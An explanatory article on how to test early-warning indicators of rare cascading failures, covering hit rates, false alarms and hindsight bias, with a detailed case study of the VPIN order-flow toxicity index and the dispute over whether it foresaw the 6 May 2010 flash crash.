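# How to test whether an early-warning indicator predicts rare cascading failures

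## What does it mean for an indicator to predict a rare failure?

An early-warning indicator is a quantity, measured over time, that its proponents say changes before a defined kind of failure. For example, volcanologists count small earthquakes under a volcano, and bank supervisors track the growth of credit. Indicators are hardest to judge when the failures are rare and spread once they start, because there are few past cases to check against.

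A failure that spreads in this way is called a cascading failure. One part breaks and causes others to break, and the total damage far exceeds the first fault. Suppose that on a hot afternoon, a power line in an electricity grid sags into a tree and switches off. Its current immediately moves to the neighbouring lines. If those lines were already near their limits, one of them overheats and switches off too, leaving even fewer lines to carry the load. Eventually the city loses power, although one repair crew could have fixed the original fault by evening. On a cool day, with the lines carrying half their capacity, the same fault would have had no noticeable effect.

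The trigger for a cascading blackout is close to random, but engineers can measure how heavily loaded the lines are, which is the condition that lets a failure spread. That makes an indicator appealing, but testing one is difficult because a grid can stay in a dangerous state for weeks without a tree touching a line.

### The parts of a warning claim

"Overloaded grids tend to black out" is true but too vague to test. To make a testable prediction, the grid operator could calculate the past week's peak load on the main lines, as a share of their capacity, every Sunday night. If it exceeds 90 percent, the operator would predict that a blackout cutting off at least 100,000 customers for an hour or more will follow within seven days.

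The peak load is the indicator and 90 percent is the threshold. Crossing the threshold starts an alarm. The event is the blackout, defined so that an outsider can tell whether and when it happened. The horizon is the seven days within which an event counts as predicted. The lead time is the actual time between the first valid alarm and the blackout.

Changing the threshold, the event, the way load is measured or the required lead time changes the claim. Lowering the threshold to 80 percent will catch more blackouts but also raise more false alarms. If the event becomes any outage of 1,000 customers, the indicator may do well on small local faults, but that record would not show whether it predicts large ones. Hourly load and daily load are different indicators, even if they share a name. If operators need an hour to act, a two-minute warning is no use to them, so requiring an hour's lead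 time will turn some successes into failures.

The horizon is the easiest part of a prediction to abuse, because a longer one gives even a random alarm more chance of coming true. Suppose each week has a 1 percent chance of a large blackout, independent of other weeks. A random alarm then has a 1 percent chance of being followed by a blackout within a week, about 41 percent within a year, and about 93 percent within five years. A warning of a crash "in the coming years" can likewise come true by chance.

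The World Meteorological Organization's *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) requires a weather forecast to state the place, the period and the exact event. Its example is a forecast of more than 50 mm of rain in the southern half of Madagascar tomorrow, which nobody can check until forecasters and users agree which area counts as the southern half and at what hour tomorrow begins. According to the guide, warnings for smaller areas are more useful but miss more events and raise more false alarms. A vague indicator can therefore score higher than a precise one, so comparing their scores makes sense only if both are tested on the same event over the same horizon.

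### Counting alarms and events

Once the claim is complete, we can score it by counting. The following results for the grid indicator are invented and cover 1,000 weeks, about nineteen years.

| | Blackout within the week | No blackout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alarm | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, calls the four inner cells hits (8), false alarms (99), misses (2) and correct negatives (891). Four numbers follow from them:

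- The base rate, how often the event occurs whatever the indicator shows, is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent.
- The hit rate, the share of events that an alarm preceded, is 8 in 10, or 80 percent.
- The false alarm rate, the share of event-free weeks that had an alarm, is 99 in 990, or 10 percent.
- Precision, the share of alarms that an event followed, is 8 in 107, or about 7.5 percent.

The indicator caught four blackouts in five, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false, so an advocate and a critic can both cite accurate figures. Bayes' rule, which relates these rates, shows that this combination is normal when events are rare. An alarm still raises the chance of a blackout from 1 percent to 7.5 percent. Whether that is enough depends on what a response costs, and *Forecast verification* accepts deliberate over-warning where a miss is very expensive, as with fog at airports.

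Accuracy, the share of all weeks that the indicator got right, is a popular score but close to useless here. The indicator's accuracy is 89.9 percent, which is lower than the 99 percent that an alarm that never sounds would score.

Even specialists confuse these numbers. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003. They had actually computed the share of warnings that no tornado followed, which is one minus precision and which meteorologists call the false alarm *ratio*. Their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), surveyed articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals and found that 10 of the 26 that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. In the grid example, confusing the two would be a large error, because the rate is 10 percent and the ratio is 93 percent.

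Small counts also make the hit rate uncertain. If an indicator gives warning of eight failures out of ten, a standard 95 percent confidence interval around its hit rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. With one event there is hardly anything to compute. Someone who finds in hindsight that a measurement rose before a single disaster has put a 1 in the top left cell of the table and left the other three blank. Many indicators begin this way, including VPIN, an index of imbalance between buying and selling whose inventors said it gave warning of the US market crash of 6 May 2010.

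### Hindsight bias

People worry less about the blank cells because the filled one feels so convincing. Roese and Vohs (2012) review the research on that feeling in *Hindsight Bias*. Once people know an outcome, they tend to judge it more predictable than they did, or would have, beforehand.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave the classic demonstration in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). In *Hindsight bias*, a later note on its origins, he gives much of the credit to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which describes how a naval commander took the blame for missing signals that had been buried in noise. In Fischhoff's experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four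 other groups each read it with a final sentence that reported a different outcome as what had happened. Only one of those endings was true, and the students could not tell which.

For the Nepal war, with twenty English-speaking students in each group, the average answers were these:

| Outcome | Probability from students told no ending | Probability from students told of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
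| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

People rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, whether or not it really had. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. The reported outcome was rated more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In terms of odds, the increase was larger for less likely outcomes. That would be a problem for anyone who studies rare failures, though part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a group that happens to start with a low estimate leaves more room for a large ratio.

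Students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students who knew no ending rated it 4.28, those who believed in a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who believed in a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Students' beliefs about the outcome changed which facts seemed relevant. An analyst who searches the records after a crash for the series that mattered is also judging relevance while knowing the outcome, and is subject to the same bias.

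Trying to set the knowledge aside did not help much. In a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students had to guess how others who did not know the ending had answered, and the reported outcome gained 8.7 points.

It is still reasonable to learn from outcomes. Fischhoff grants that when well-defined events recur, a new case should change one's estimate. Roese and Vohs say that people can properly use knowledge of an outcome to guide present and future decisions, but go wrong when they use it to judge what somebody could have known earlier. So a disaster is a good source of a hypothesis about an indicator, but it should not also count as that hypothesis's first successful prediction.

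Later work supports the existence of the bias, but its size remains uncertain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size as that correlation. Close replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have given different results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a shift of only 0.12 standard deviations across all their comparisons combined. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry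 in a public atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, but its wording is so close to the Brazilian result that the two may be the same study.

Hindsight bias can even shift different judgments in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations moved toward the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it had been went down. The bias is real but modest on average, and nobody can say how much it affects one expert's account of one crash. Roese and Vohs report that the bias is stronger when the causal story is better, and that surprising outcomes produce it only when people find a way to make sense of them. Proposed indicators nearly always come with a mechanism, which is a reason to take them seriously but is also what is most likely to make a lucky match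 look inevitable.

Telling people about hindsight bias does not eliminate it, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review that looks back on Fischhoff's paper.

### Errors that need no psychology

Looking back also invites errors that a perfect memory would not prevent. If a program ranks a thousand data series by how sharply they rose before one crash, the top series will look like a better predictor than it is. This is data snooping, which means trying many indicators or settings on the same data and reporting the best as if it had been the only one tried. Studying only the weeks before disasters is also an error, because it leaves false alarms uncounted, and so is choosing the threshold after seeing where the indicator peaked.

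The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Many scientists now preregister their studies, meaning that they register their hypotheses and analysis plans before they see the data. One argument for doing so was that it would protect them from hindsight bias. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested that argument in *Preregistration and hindsight bias* and found no connection between preregistration and the bias. Rubin gives the numbers in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*: among 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences, the correlation between having preregistered and finding one's results expected afterwards was −0.01. The researchers were rating their own expectations, so this is weak evidence about the bias itself. It also does not affect the statistical case for preregistration. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* explains that the statistical danger is the freedom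 to choose among many possible analyses once the data are in, and that a dated plan lets outsiders see whether anybody used that freedom.

### What a warning claim has to survive

Both kinds of error make an indicator look good in retrospect, and a handful of questions will expose most of them.

- Was the reading unusual before the event began? A peak load of 91 percent ahead of a blackout means little if dozens of quiet weeks had loads as high. The reading also has to date from before the first line failed, since a failure in progress drives up many measurements by itself.
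- Does it add anything to known predictors? *Forecast verification* uses the word skill for accuracy beyond that of a simple reference forecast, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. If the temperature alone picks out the same weeks, the load index has no incremental value, however high its hit rate.
- How often is it wrong? The answer needs all four cells of the table, counted over every week on record.
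- Does it come in time for somebody to act?
- How many alternatives did its inventors try? The count includes the thresholds, horizons and definitions of the event that they dropped along the way.
- Did it work on events that had not yet happened when they fixed the indicator, the threshold and the scoring rule? For rare failures this is the slowest question to answer. At the grid's base rate, ten new blackouts would take another nineteen years.

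## What was claimed about order-flow toxicity and the 2010 crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Traders call this the flash crash. It is convenient for testing an early-warning indicator because the exchanges recorded every trade, so researchers can calculate the value any proposed index would have had in each minute of that day.

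### The afternoon of 6 May

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released the official account of the crash on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of their summary.

The crash began in E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies and were then worth roughly $50,000 each. Investors were already worried about the European debt crisis. At about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began falling sharply, and the New York Stock Exchange's automatic pauses in individual shares became much more frequent than usual. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 percent, and offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the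 early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or speed. It sold the contracts in about twenty minutes. The company had made a sale at least this large once in the previous twelve months, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time.

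High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell many times a minute, were probably the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process, and the fund's program sold faster because it followed volume. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

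A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45 p.m. The sudden fall had triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems, and staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market. The only quotes left for some shares were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade on, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

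### How a fall becomes a cascade

A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, earning the difference. When sellers outnumber buyers, it ends up holding contracts it cannot quickly resell, which lose value if the price keeps falling. Eventually it reaches its limit and either sells what it holds or stops making offers. The next seller then finds fewer buyers and pushes the price down further, which brings other market makers closer to their own limits, much as the failure of an overloaded power line adds load to others. Falling prices also trigger stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level.

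Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues measured those limits in *The Flash Crash*, using confidential records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. The high-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, net, on 6 May or the three days before. According to the regulators, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought in the thirteen minutes after 2:32. That was at least five times what the two groups had been willing to hold.

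Their records also show that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before it, though the slower market makers' behaviour did change. In the E-mini, market makers' limited capacity may therefore explain more than their withdrawal does. The evidence for withdrawal is stronger in individual shares, where firms told the regulators that they had pulled out.

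Most of the excess selling went to other traders, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs. They would buy the E-mini when it was cheap and sell SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, in effect connecting the E-mini's sellers to buyers in the stock market. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that this connection failed. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) reports that prices for the same thing in different markets drifted unusually far apart seconds before they collapsed. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen suggests that measuring this gap might give three to ten minutes of warning. They too found their signal by looking back at the crash, and they call the evidence "suggestive" in the abstract of their paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*.

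### The older model: PIN

VPIN grew out of an older theory that market makers lose money to traders who know something they do not. If a market maker buys from someone who knows that bad news is coming, it will soon hold something worth less than it paid. Economists call this adverse selection, and they call order flow toxic when it leaves market makers trading at a loss without realising it.

The probability of informed trading, or PIN, puts a number on this danger. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, set out the model. In each trading period there is a probability α that some traders learn news that others lack. If they do, they send orders at an average rate of μ per period, all buying if the news is good and all selling if it is bad. Uninformed traders send ε buy orders and ε sell orders per period on average, whether or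 not there is news. The share of orders that come from informed traders is therefore

PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

Suppose news arrives on 40 percent of days and brings 50 informed orders each time, while uninformed traders send 40 buy and 40 sell orders every day. Informed orders then average 20 a day and uninformed ones 80, so PIN is 20/100, or 0.2.

PIN also determines the gap a market maker must set between its first buying and selling prices of the day. If good and bad news are equally likely, the gap should be PIN times the difference between the asset's value after good news and after bad news. With a PIN of 0.2 and possible values of $99 and $101, the gap is 40 cents. The gap widens as PIN rises, from zero when nobody is informed to a width that stops trading when everybody is.

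Researchers can't observe α, μ or ε directly, so they estimated them by finding the values that best fitted the daily numbers of buys and sells. This is difficult in a market as fast as the E-mini, so Easley and his co-authors looked for a simpler method. In the model, the average gap between buying and selling is approximately αμ, because uninformed buys and sells roughly cancel, and average total volume is αμ + 2ε. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of PIN directly from trading data.

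They also used a broader idea of information. A trader who holds a futures contract for a few minutes can lose money to any large, persistent seller, including one who is only hedging. The mutual fund's sale would therefore count as toxic even if the fund knew nothing special about share prices.

### Building VPIN step by step

VPIN stands for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. Its calculation has five steps:

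1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, usually one-fiftieth of an average day's trading. A trade too big for one bucket spills over into the next. An average day fills 50 buckets, but trading on 6 May 2010 was heavy enough to produce 137 readings. The inventors' reason for measuring time by volume is that important news brings more trading, so the index should update faster when there is more to learn.
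2. Estimate how much of each bucket was buying and how much was selling. Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so this means asking which of them was the more eager, and trading records often do not show that.
3. Take the difference between the two amounts and ignore its sign.
4. Add up the differences over the latest 50 buckets and divide by the total volume in those buckets. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is VPIN. Each time a bucket fills, the oldest one drops out.
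5. Convert the result to a percentile of VPIN's own history. A reading at the 95th percentile is higher than 95 percent of the readings in the sample.

The inventors changed the second step between papers. In 2011 they used a tick rule on one-minute bars. It counts everything traded in a minute as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. In 2012 they switched to bulk volume classification, which splits each minute's volume according to the size of the price change:

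buying volume = total volume × Z(price change / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of one-minute price changes, and Z converts the result into a share between 0 and 1 using the normal distribution. Half the volume counts as buying if the price does not move, and about 16 percent does if the price falls by one standard deviation.

Take an invented bucket of 1,000 contracts that three minutes of trading fill:

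| Minute | Contracts | Price change | Buying, tick rule | Buying, bulk method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −1σ | 0 | 63 |
| 2 | 300 | +0.5σ | 300 | 207 |
| 3 | 300 | −2σ | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 300 | 277 |

With the tick rule, 700 contracts count as selling and 300 as buying, a difference of 400, or 0.40 of the bucket. The bulk method gives 723 and 277, a difference of 446, or about 0.45. The results are close here, but they can differ more when trading is so heavy that one minute fills a whole bucket. The tick rule then counts the entire bucket as either buying or selling, while the bulk method still splits it between the two.

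If VPIN averaged four buckets instead of 50, imbalances of 0.20, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.45 would give a value of about 0.26. If the next bucket had an imbalance of 0.60, it would replace the 0.20 and VPIN would rise to about 0.36. With 50 buckets, a single new one can move VPIN by at most 0.02, so the index rises far only when trading stays one-sided for a long time. Because the third step ignores the sign of the imbalance, heavy buying can raise VPIN as easily as heavy selling, so VPIN does not show which way the price will go.

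In their 2012 paper, Easley and colleagues report that VPIN averages around 0.23 and reached nearly 0.5 on the day of the crash. They calculated percentiles from a sample covering January 2008 to June 2011. Anyone watching on 6 May 2010 would have had only the data from before the crash, although they report that the distributions before and after it are nearly identical.

### Why it might give warning

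The theory gives a good reason to expect a warning. Market makers cannot see who is trading with them, but they can see that orders keep coming from one side. If that continues, they build up losing positions until they can take on no more. The market can therefore be fragile for some time before the price collapses, like a power grid whose lines are nearly full. VPIN would only have to show that the market could not absorb 75,000 contracts, not that a mutual fund would start selling them at 2:32. The company's earlier sale caused no such crash, which fits this idea, though it was also much slower.

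In *The Exchange of Flow Toxicity* (2011), Easley and colleagues add a reason for market makers to leave suddenly, which is that misjudging toxicity costs them more in one direction than in the other. They suggest that this may help explain why offers to buy disappeared on 6 May.

But we cannot tell from the theory which percentile is dangerous, how soon trouble should follow, or how often a high reading passes harmlessly. The comparison with a grid also has a weak point, because the traders whom Kirilenko and his co-authors classed as market makers kept small positions and unwound them during the day. A one-sided morning therefore need not have left them holding many contracts at 2:32, when VPIN's 50 buckets still covered several hours of trading.

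### What the inventors claimed

The inventors first made their case for the crash in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, where Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011) say that VPIN captured rising toxicity "in the hours and days prior to collapse". Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, a reply by the index's main critics, quote the specific readings:

| New York time, 6 May 2010 | Claimed reading | Time before 2:32 p.m. |
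|---|---|---|
| 11:55 a.m. | Above the 90th percentile | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 1:08 p.m. | Above the 95th percentile | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 2:30 p.m. | Highest in the E-mini's history | 2 minutes |

The paper dates the start of the crash to 2:32 p.m., when the mutual fund began selling. Counting from 2:41, when the steepest fall began, would add nine minutes to each lead time.

VPIN's inventors made similar but less detailed claims to the press. Marcos López de Prado told Bloomberg in October 2010 that the measure could have anticipated a high probability of a crisis "two hours in advance." That lead time matches a threshold at the 90th percentile, which by definition a tenth of all readings exceed. In Glaser (2010), *Metric predicts stock market 'flash' crashes*, a Cornell University article, Maureen O'Hara said, "An hour or more before the flash crash our measure hit historic levels."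 According to the paper, VPIN was above its 95th percentile at that point but did not set a record until 2:30, so the published readings do not show a record an hour before the crash.

The 2012 paper describes the record more cautiously, as VPIN's highest level in a sample that began in 2008, whereas the E-mini has traded since 1997. It repeats that VPIN was extreme, again defined as above the 90th percentile, at least two hours before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko dispute both that VPIN was at a record before the crash and that it measures the imbalance between buying and selling.

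The 2012 paper's second example is from 14 March 2011, during the nuclear crisis at Fukushima in Japan, when S&P 500 futures fell about 2.5 percent in evening trading. VPIN had reached its 97th percentile by 3 p.m., at least three hours before the drop. This is better evidence than another look at 6 May because the first VPIN paper was already public. It is still not a prospective test, since the inventors changed how they classified trades after that first paper and picked the episode after seeing it.

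### What they wanted to do with it

VPIN's inventors proposed that market makers could use it to adjust their prices before losses forced them out of the market, and that investors could use it to time large orders to avoid toxic periods. They also proposed a financial contract tied to VPIN. Market makers could use it to hedge against unexpectedly high toxicity, so they might stay in the market when they would otherwise leave. The contract's price would also reflect how much toxicity traders expected.

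Regulators could slow or halt trading when VPIN was high, without waiting for prices to collapse. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, the inventors gave the example in 2011 of a temporary halt whenever VPIN passed its 90th percentile. Each false alarm would then stop people from trading when nothing unusual was about to happen. Glaser reports that the CFTC and an advisory board of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, had expressed interest in VPIN.

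The first paper on VPIN and the crash is dated 19 November 2010, more than six months after the event. The 2012 paper discloses that its authors had applied for a patent on VPIN and had a financial interest in it. VPIN was also a trademark of Tudor Investment Corporation, where López de Prado ran high-frequency futures trading. These interests are a reason to want independent checks of the VPIN readings, but they do not make the readings wrong.

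## Was the reading unusual before the crash began?

VPIN's inventors said that the index had reached a record by 2:30 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, just before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko checked this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011) by recalculating VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. Their charts use Chicago time, so 1:30 p.m. on the charts is 2:30 p.m. in New York.

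Most of the inventors' account was correct. The tick-rule version of VPIN rose steadily through the day, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 at 2:30 p.m. But it had been higher than that on 26 earlier days, or 4.3 percent of the days in the sample before the crash, which is about once a month. The bulk-method version had passed its own 2:30 level on 49 earlier days, or 8.1 percent.

These counts slightly understate how unusual the VPIN reading was, because they compare a mid-afternoon reading with the peaks of earlier days, which had until the close to reach them. Still, an alarm set at 0.53 would have gone off on 26 earlier days. Even if VPIN were unrelated to crashes, a day picked at random would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of reaching this level, or 8 percent with the bulk method. With only one crash, examined afterwards, this is weak evidence in VPIN's favour.

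### Why the record came too late

VPIN set a record on 6 May, but only after the crash was over. Between about 2:40 and 2:55 p.m., trading was so heavy that a bucket of 40,000 contracts filled in less than a minute. The tick rule counts all of a minute's volume as either buying or selling, so these buckets had imbalances close to 1 regardless of the real mix of trades. As they replaced older buckets in the average, VPIN kept climbing, and it peaked after 3 p.m., when most prices had recovered.

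A chart of VPIN's daily peaks shows a spike on 6 May that only 6 June 2008 comes close to matching. The crash itself produced most of the 6 May spike, so the spike doesn't show that VPIN gave a warning beforehand. To see what an observer could have known before the crash, we have to use only the readings up to 2:30 that day.

### The starting point changes the answer

VPIN also depends on where the first bucket begins. Starting the count 100 contracts later moves every bucket boundary, which changes how the one-minute bars divide between buckets and so changes the imbalances. To measure this effect, Andersen and Bondarenko calculated the tick-rule index 400 times for 6 May. The first run started with the day's first trade, the second after 100 contracts, and so on up to 39,900, just short of a full bucket.

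At 2:30 p.m. the 400 versions ranged from 0.52 to 0.56, and at 3:00 p.m. from 0.66 to 0.74. The gap between the highest and lowest averaged nearly 10 percent of the median over the day and at times approached 20 percent. The versions also did not move together, and one that was among the highest just before the crash fell as prices collapsed. But none of the 400 reached a record before the crash, so an unlucky choice of starting point does not explain why the critics failed to find one.

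VPIN's inventors ran a similar check with 1,000 starting points and called the differences negligible. The standard deviation across starting points was about 0.015 on average and just over 0.02 on 6 May, which is consistent with the critics' range. The two sides disagree about whether such differences matter, and that depends on how close the index is to a threshold. If an exchange had planned to halt trading at 0.54, whether the halt came before 2:30 could have depended on a choice about the first day of data, years earlier.

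VPIN ignores the sign of each imbalance, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, and averaging 50 buckets does not remove this noise. When Andersen and Bondarenko kept the signs, two versions that had differed widely became almost identical. In the signed index, selling pressure built from about 1 p.m. and jumped just after 2 p.m. They note that this could look like a warning in retrospect, but that a signed index may do little more than follow the price.

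A later paper, *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013), restarts the buckets every trading day, which makes the index easier to replicate. Another researcher can then check a day's values with that day's trades, the bucket size and the preceding 50 buckets, without an identical record of every trade since the sample began.

### Unusual compared with what?

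VPIN's reading looks rarer in the later paper, which covers a longer period, from February 2006 to March 2011. With the bulk method, the index passed its 2:30 level about 13 times a year, compared with about 20 in the shorter sample. It passed the level it had reached an hour before the crash on about 20 percent of days, compared with 31 percent. The frequencies fell because the longer sample included 2006, when VPIN never got that high, not because anything about 6 May had changed.

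Readings were low in 2006 partly because people traded less. Average daily volume in the E-mini rose from about 970,000 contracts in 2006 to more than 2 million in 2010. A bucket of 36,500 contracts filled in 22 minutes of regular trading in the quietest month of the sample and in 4.5 minutes in the busiest. A bucket that fills quickly contains fewer one-minute bars, so buying and selling have less chance to cancel out and the index is higher.

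Andersen and Bondarenko corrected for this by setting each bucket at one-fiftieth of the average daily volume over the previous month. After the correction, the highest reading was on 27 February 2007, when the S&P 500 had its largest fall in about four years. It was no longer on 6 May 2010, even when that day's readings from after the crash were included.

### More than an hour above the 99th percentile?

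VPIN's inventors, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), dispute these findings in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, a rejoinder with the same title as the critics' paper. They object that the critics attacked a method the inventors do not advocate. In their reply, Andersen and Bondarenko quote the inventors as also saying that isolated higher readings in the past are irrelevant, because VPIN had been above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash.

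Requiring a high reading to last is sensible, since brief spikes may mean little. But a fair test has to apply the same requirement to earlier days. The critics did this for both versions of the index:

| New York time, 6 May 2010 | Tick-rule VPIN | Bulk VPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile at 1:30 p.m. | 95.3 | 78.7 |
| Earlier days with a higher reading | 71 (11.7%) | 189 (31.2%) |
| Earlier days above that level for at least an hour | 39 (6.4%) | 131 (21.7%) |
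| Percentile at 2:30 p.m. | 98.5 | 94.7 |
| Earlier days with a higher reading | 26 (4.3%) | 49 (8.1%) |

In these data, neither version had reached its 99th percentile by 2:30, let alone stayed above it for an hour. The level VPIN held for the last hour was also less rare than its final reading. The two sides used different data suppliers and sample periods, which may explain part of the gap between their percentiles. Andersen and Bondarenko offered to share their series with other researchers to settle the disagreement.

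### How often is a 99th-percentile reading?

If VPIN had been above its 99th percentile before the crash, that alone wouldn't show how many days had readings that high, because the percentile ranks individual readings and VPIN produces about 50 of them on an average day. Over 500 trading days, 250 of the 25,000 readings would be above the 99th percentile. Those 250 could all fall within five days, or they could be scattered over 100 days, which would be one day a week.

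High VPIN readings come in runs because two consecutive readings share 49 of their 50 buckets. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the day's highest bulk reading reached the 99th percentile on 3.1 percent of days, or about eight days a year. Each of those days must have contained about 16 such readings on average. If the readings were independent, about 40 percent of days would contain at least one.

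The same calculation gives 8.4 percent of days for the 95th percentile and 16.2 percent for the 90th. Halting trading at the 90th percentile, as the inventors suggested, would have caused halts on about 40 days a year.

### Can the alarms be both frequent and rare?

Wu, Bethel and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who had tested VPIN on 94 futures contracts, thought the critics were exaggerating the number of alarms. *Testing VPIN on Big Data* (2014) objected in particular to a remark that readings above the 99th percentile should occur once every two days. The researchers pointed out that high readings cluster, and they counted all those within a set period after the first as a single alarm. Counted this way, each contract had fewer than 20 alarms in 66 months at the 99th percentile.

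The objection is right about the one-in-two-days figure, which is only an average over readings. But Andersen and Bondarenko had made the same point about clustering in the same paragraph, and their main evidence was the count of days. That count can be compared with the Berkeley group's by applying the critics' daily percentages to 66 months, or about 1,386 trading days:

| Threshold | Days above it, at the critics' rate | Alarms counted by the Berkeley group | Days per alarm |
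|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 43 | Fewer than 20 | More than 2 |
| 90th percentile, random settings | 225 | About 140 | 1.6 |
| 90th percentile, well-chosen settings | 225 | About 40 | 5.6 |

Both counts can easily be true at the 99th percentile, or at the 90th with random settings, if a typical alarm lasts two or three days. They are harder to reconcile at the 90th percentile with well-chosen settings, because an average alarm would have to include more than a week of trading days. Part of the difference may arise because the critics studied one contract between 2008 and 2010, while the Berkeley figures are averages over 94 contracts from 2007 to 2012, for versions of VPIN with other settings.

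The two counts also have different uses. The share of days above the threshold is close to the false alarm rate, because nearly all of those days were free of crashes. A regulator can use it to estimate how much of the time a rule based on VPIN would interfere with trading. We need the number of separate alarms to calculate precision, which is the share of alarms followed by an event. An indicator can raise few alarms and still be above the threshold on many days.

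### Counting alarms when readings overlap

A run of high readings generally counts as one alarm. The alarm begins when the indicator crosses the threshold and ends when the indicator has stayed below it for a period the analyst fixed in advance. Suppose a heatwave keeps the hourly load on a power grid above the threshold for 60 hours. Those 60 readings count as one success if a blackout follows and one false alarm if none does. The amount of evidence also depends on the number of alarms rather than the number of readings. The 26 days on which VPIN exceeded 0.53 may have belonged to only a handful of episodes, since high readings were heavily concentrated in the financial crisis.

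The number of alarms can mislead on its own. If an indicator crossed its threshold in January and stayed above it all year, this would count as one alarm, and a blackout in November would give the indicator a perfect record. A fair report therefore also gives the share of time the indicator spent above its threshold.

It is also better to keep the rule for merging alarms separate from the horizon, the time within which an event must follow. Wu and colleagues used the same period for both. Lengthening that period reduces the number of alarms and gives each one more time to be followed by an event. Both effects make the indicator look better, even though it is no more informative.

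### What else looked unusual that afternoon?

Andersen and Bondarenko also tried to reconstruct what someone following several measures in real time would have seen. Using only data from before 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, they plotted each measure against the price swings that followed it and highlighted the last five days. VPIN was somewhat high but within its usual range. Trading volume and VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, gave no clear sign of a crash either. The result was the same when they left out the most turbulent months of the financial crisis.

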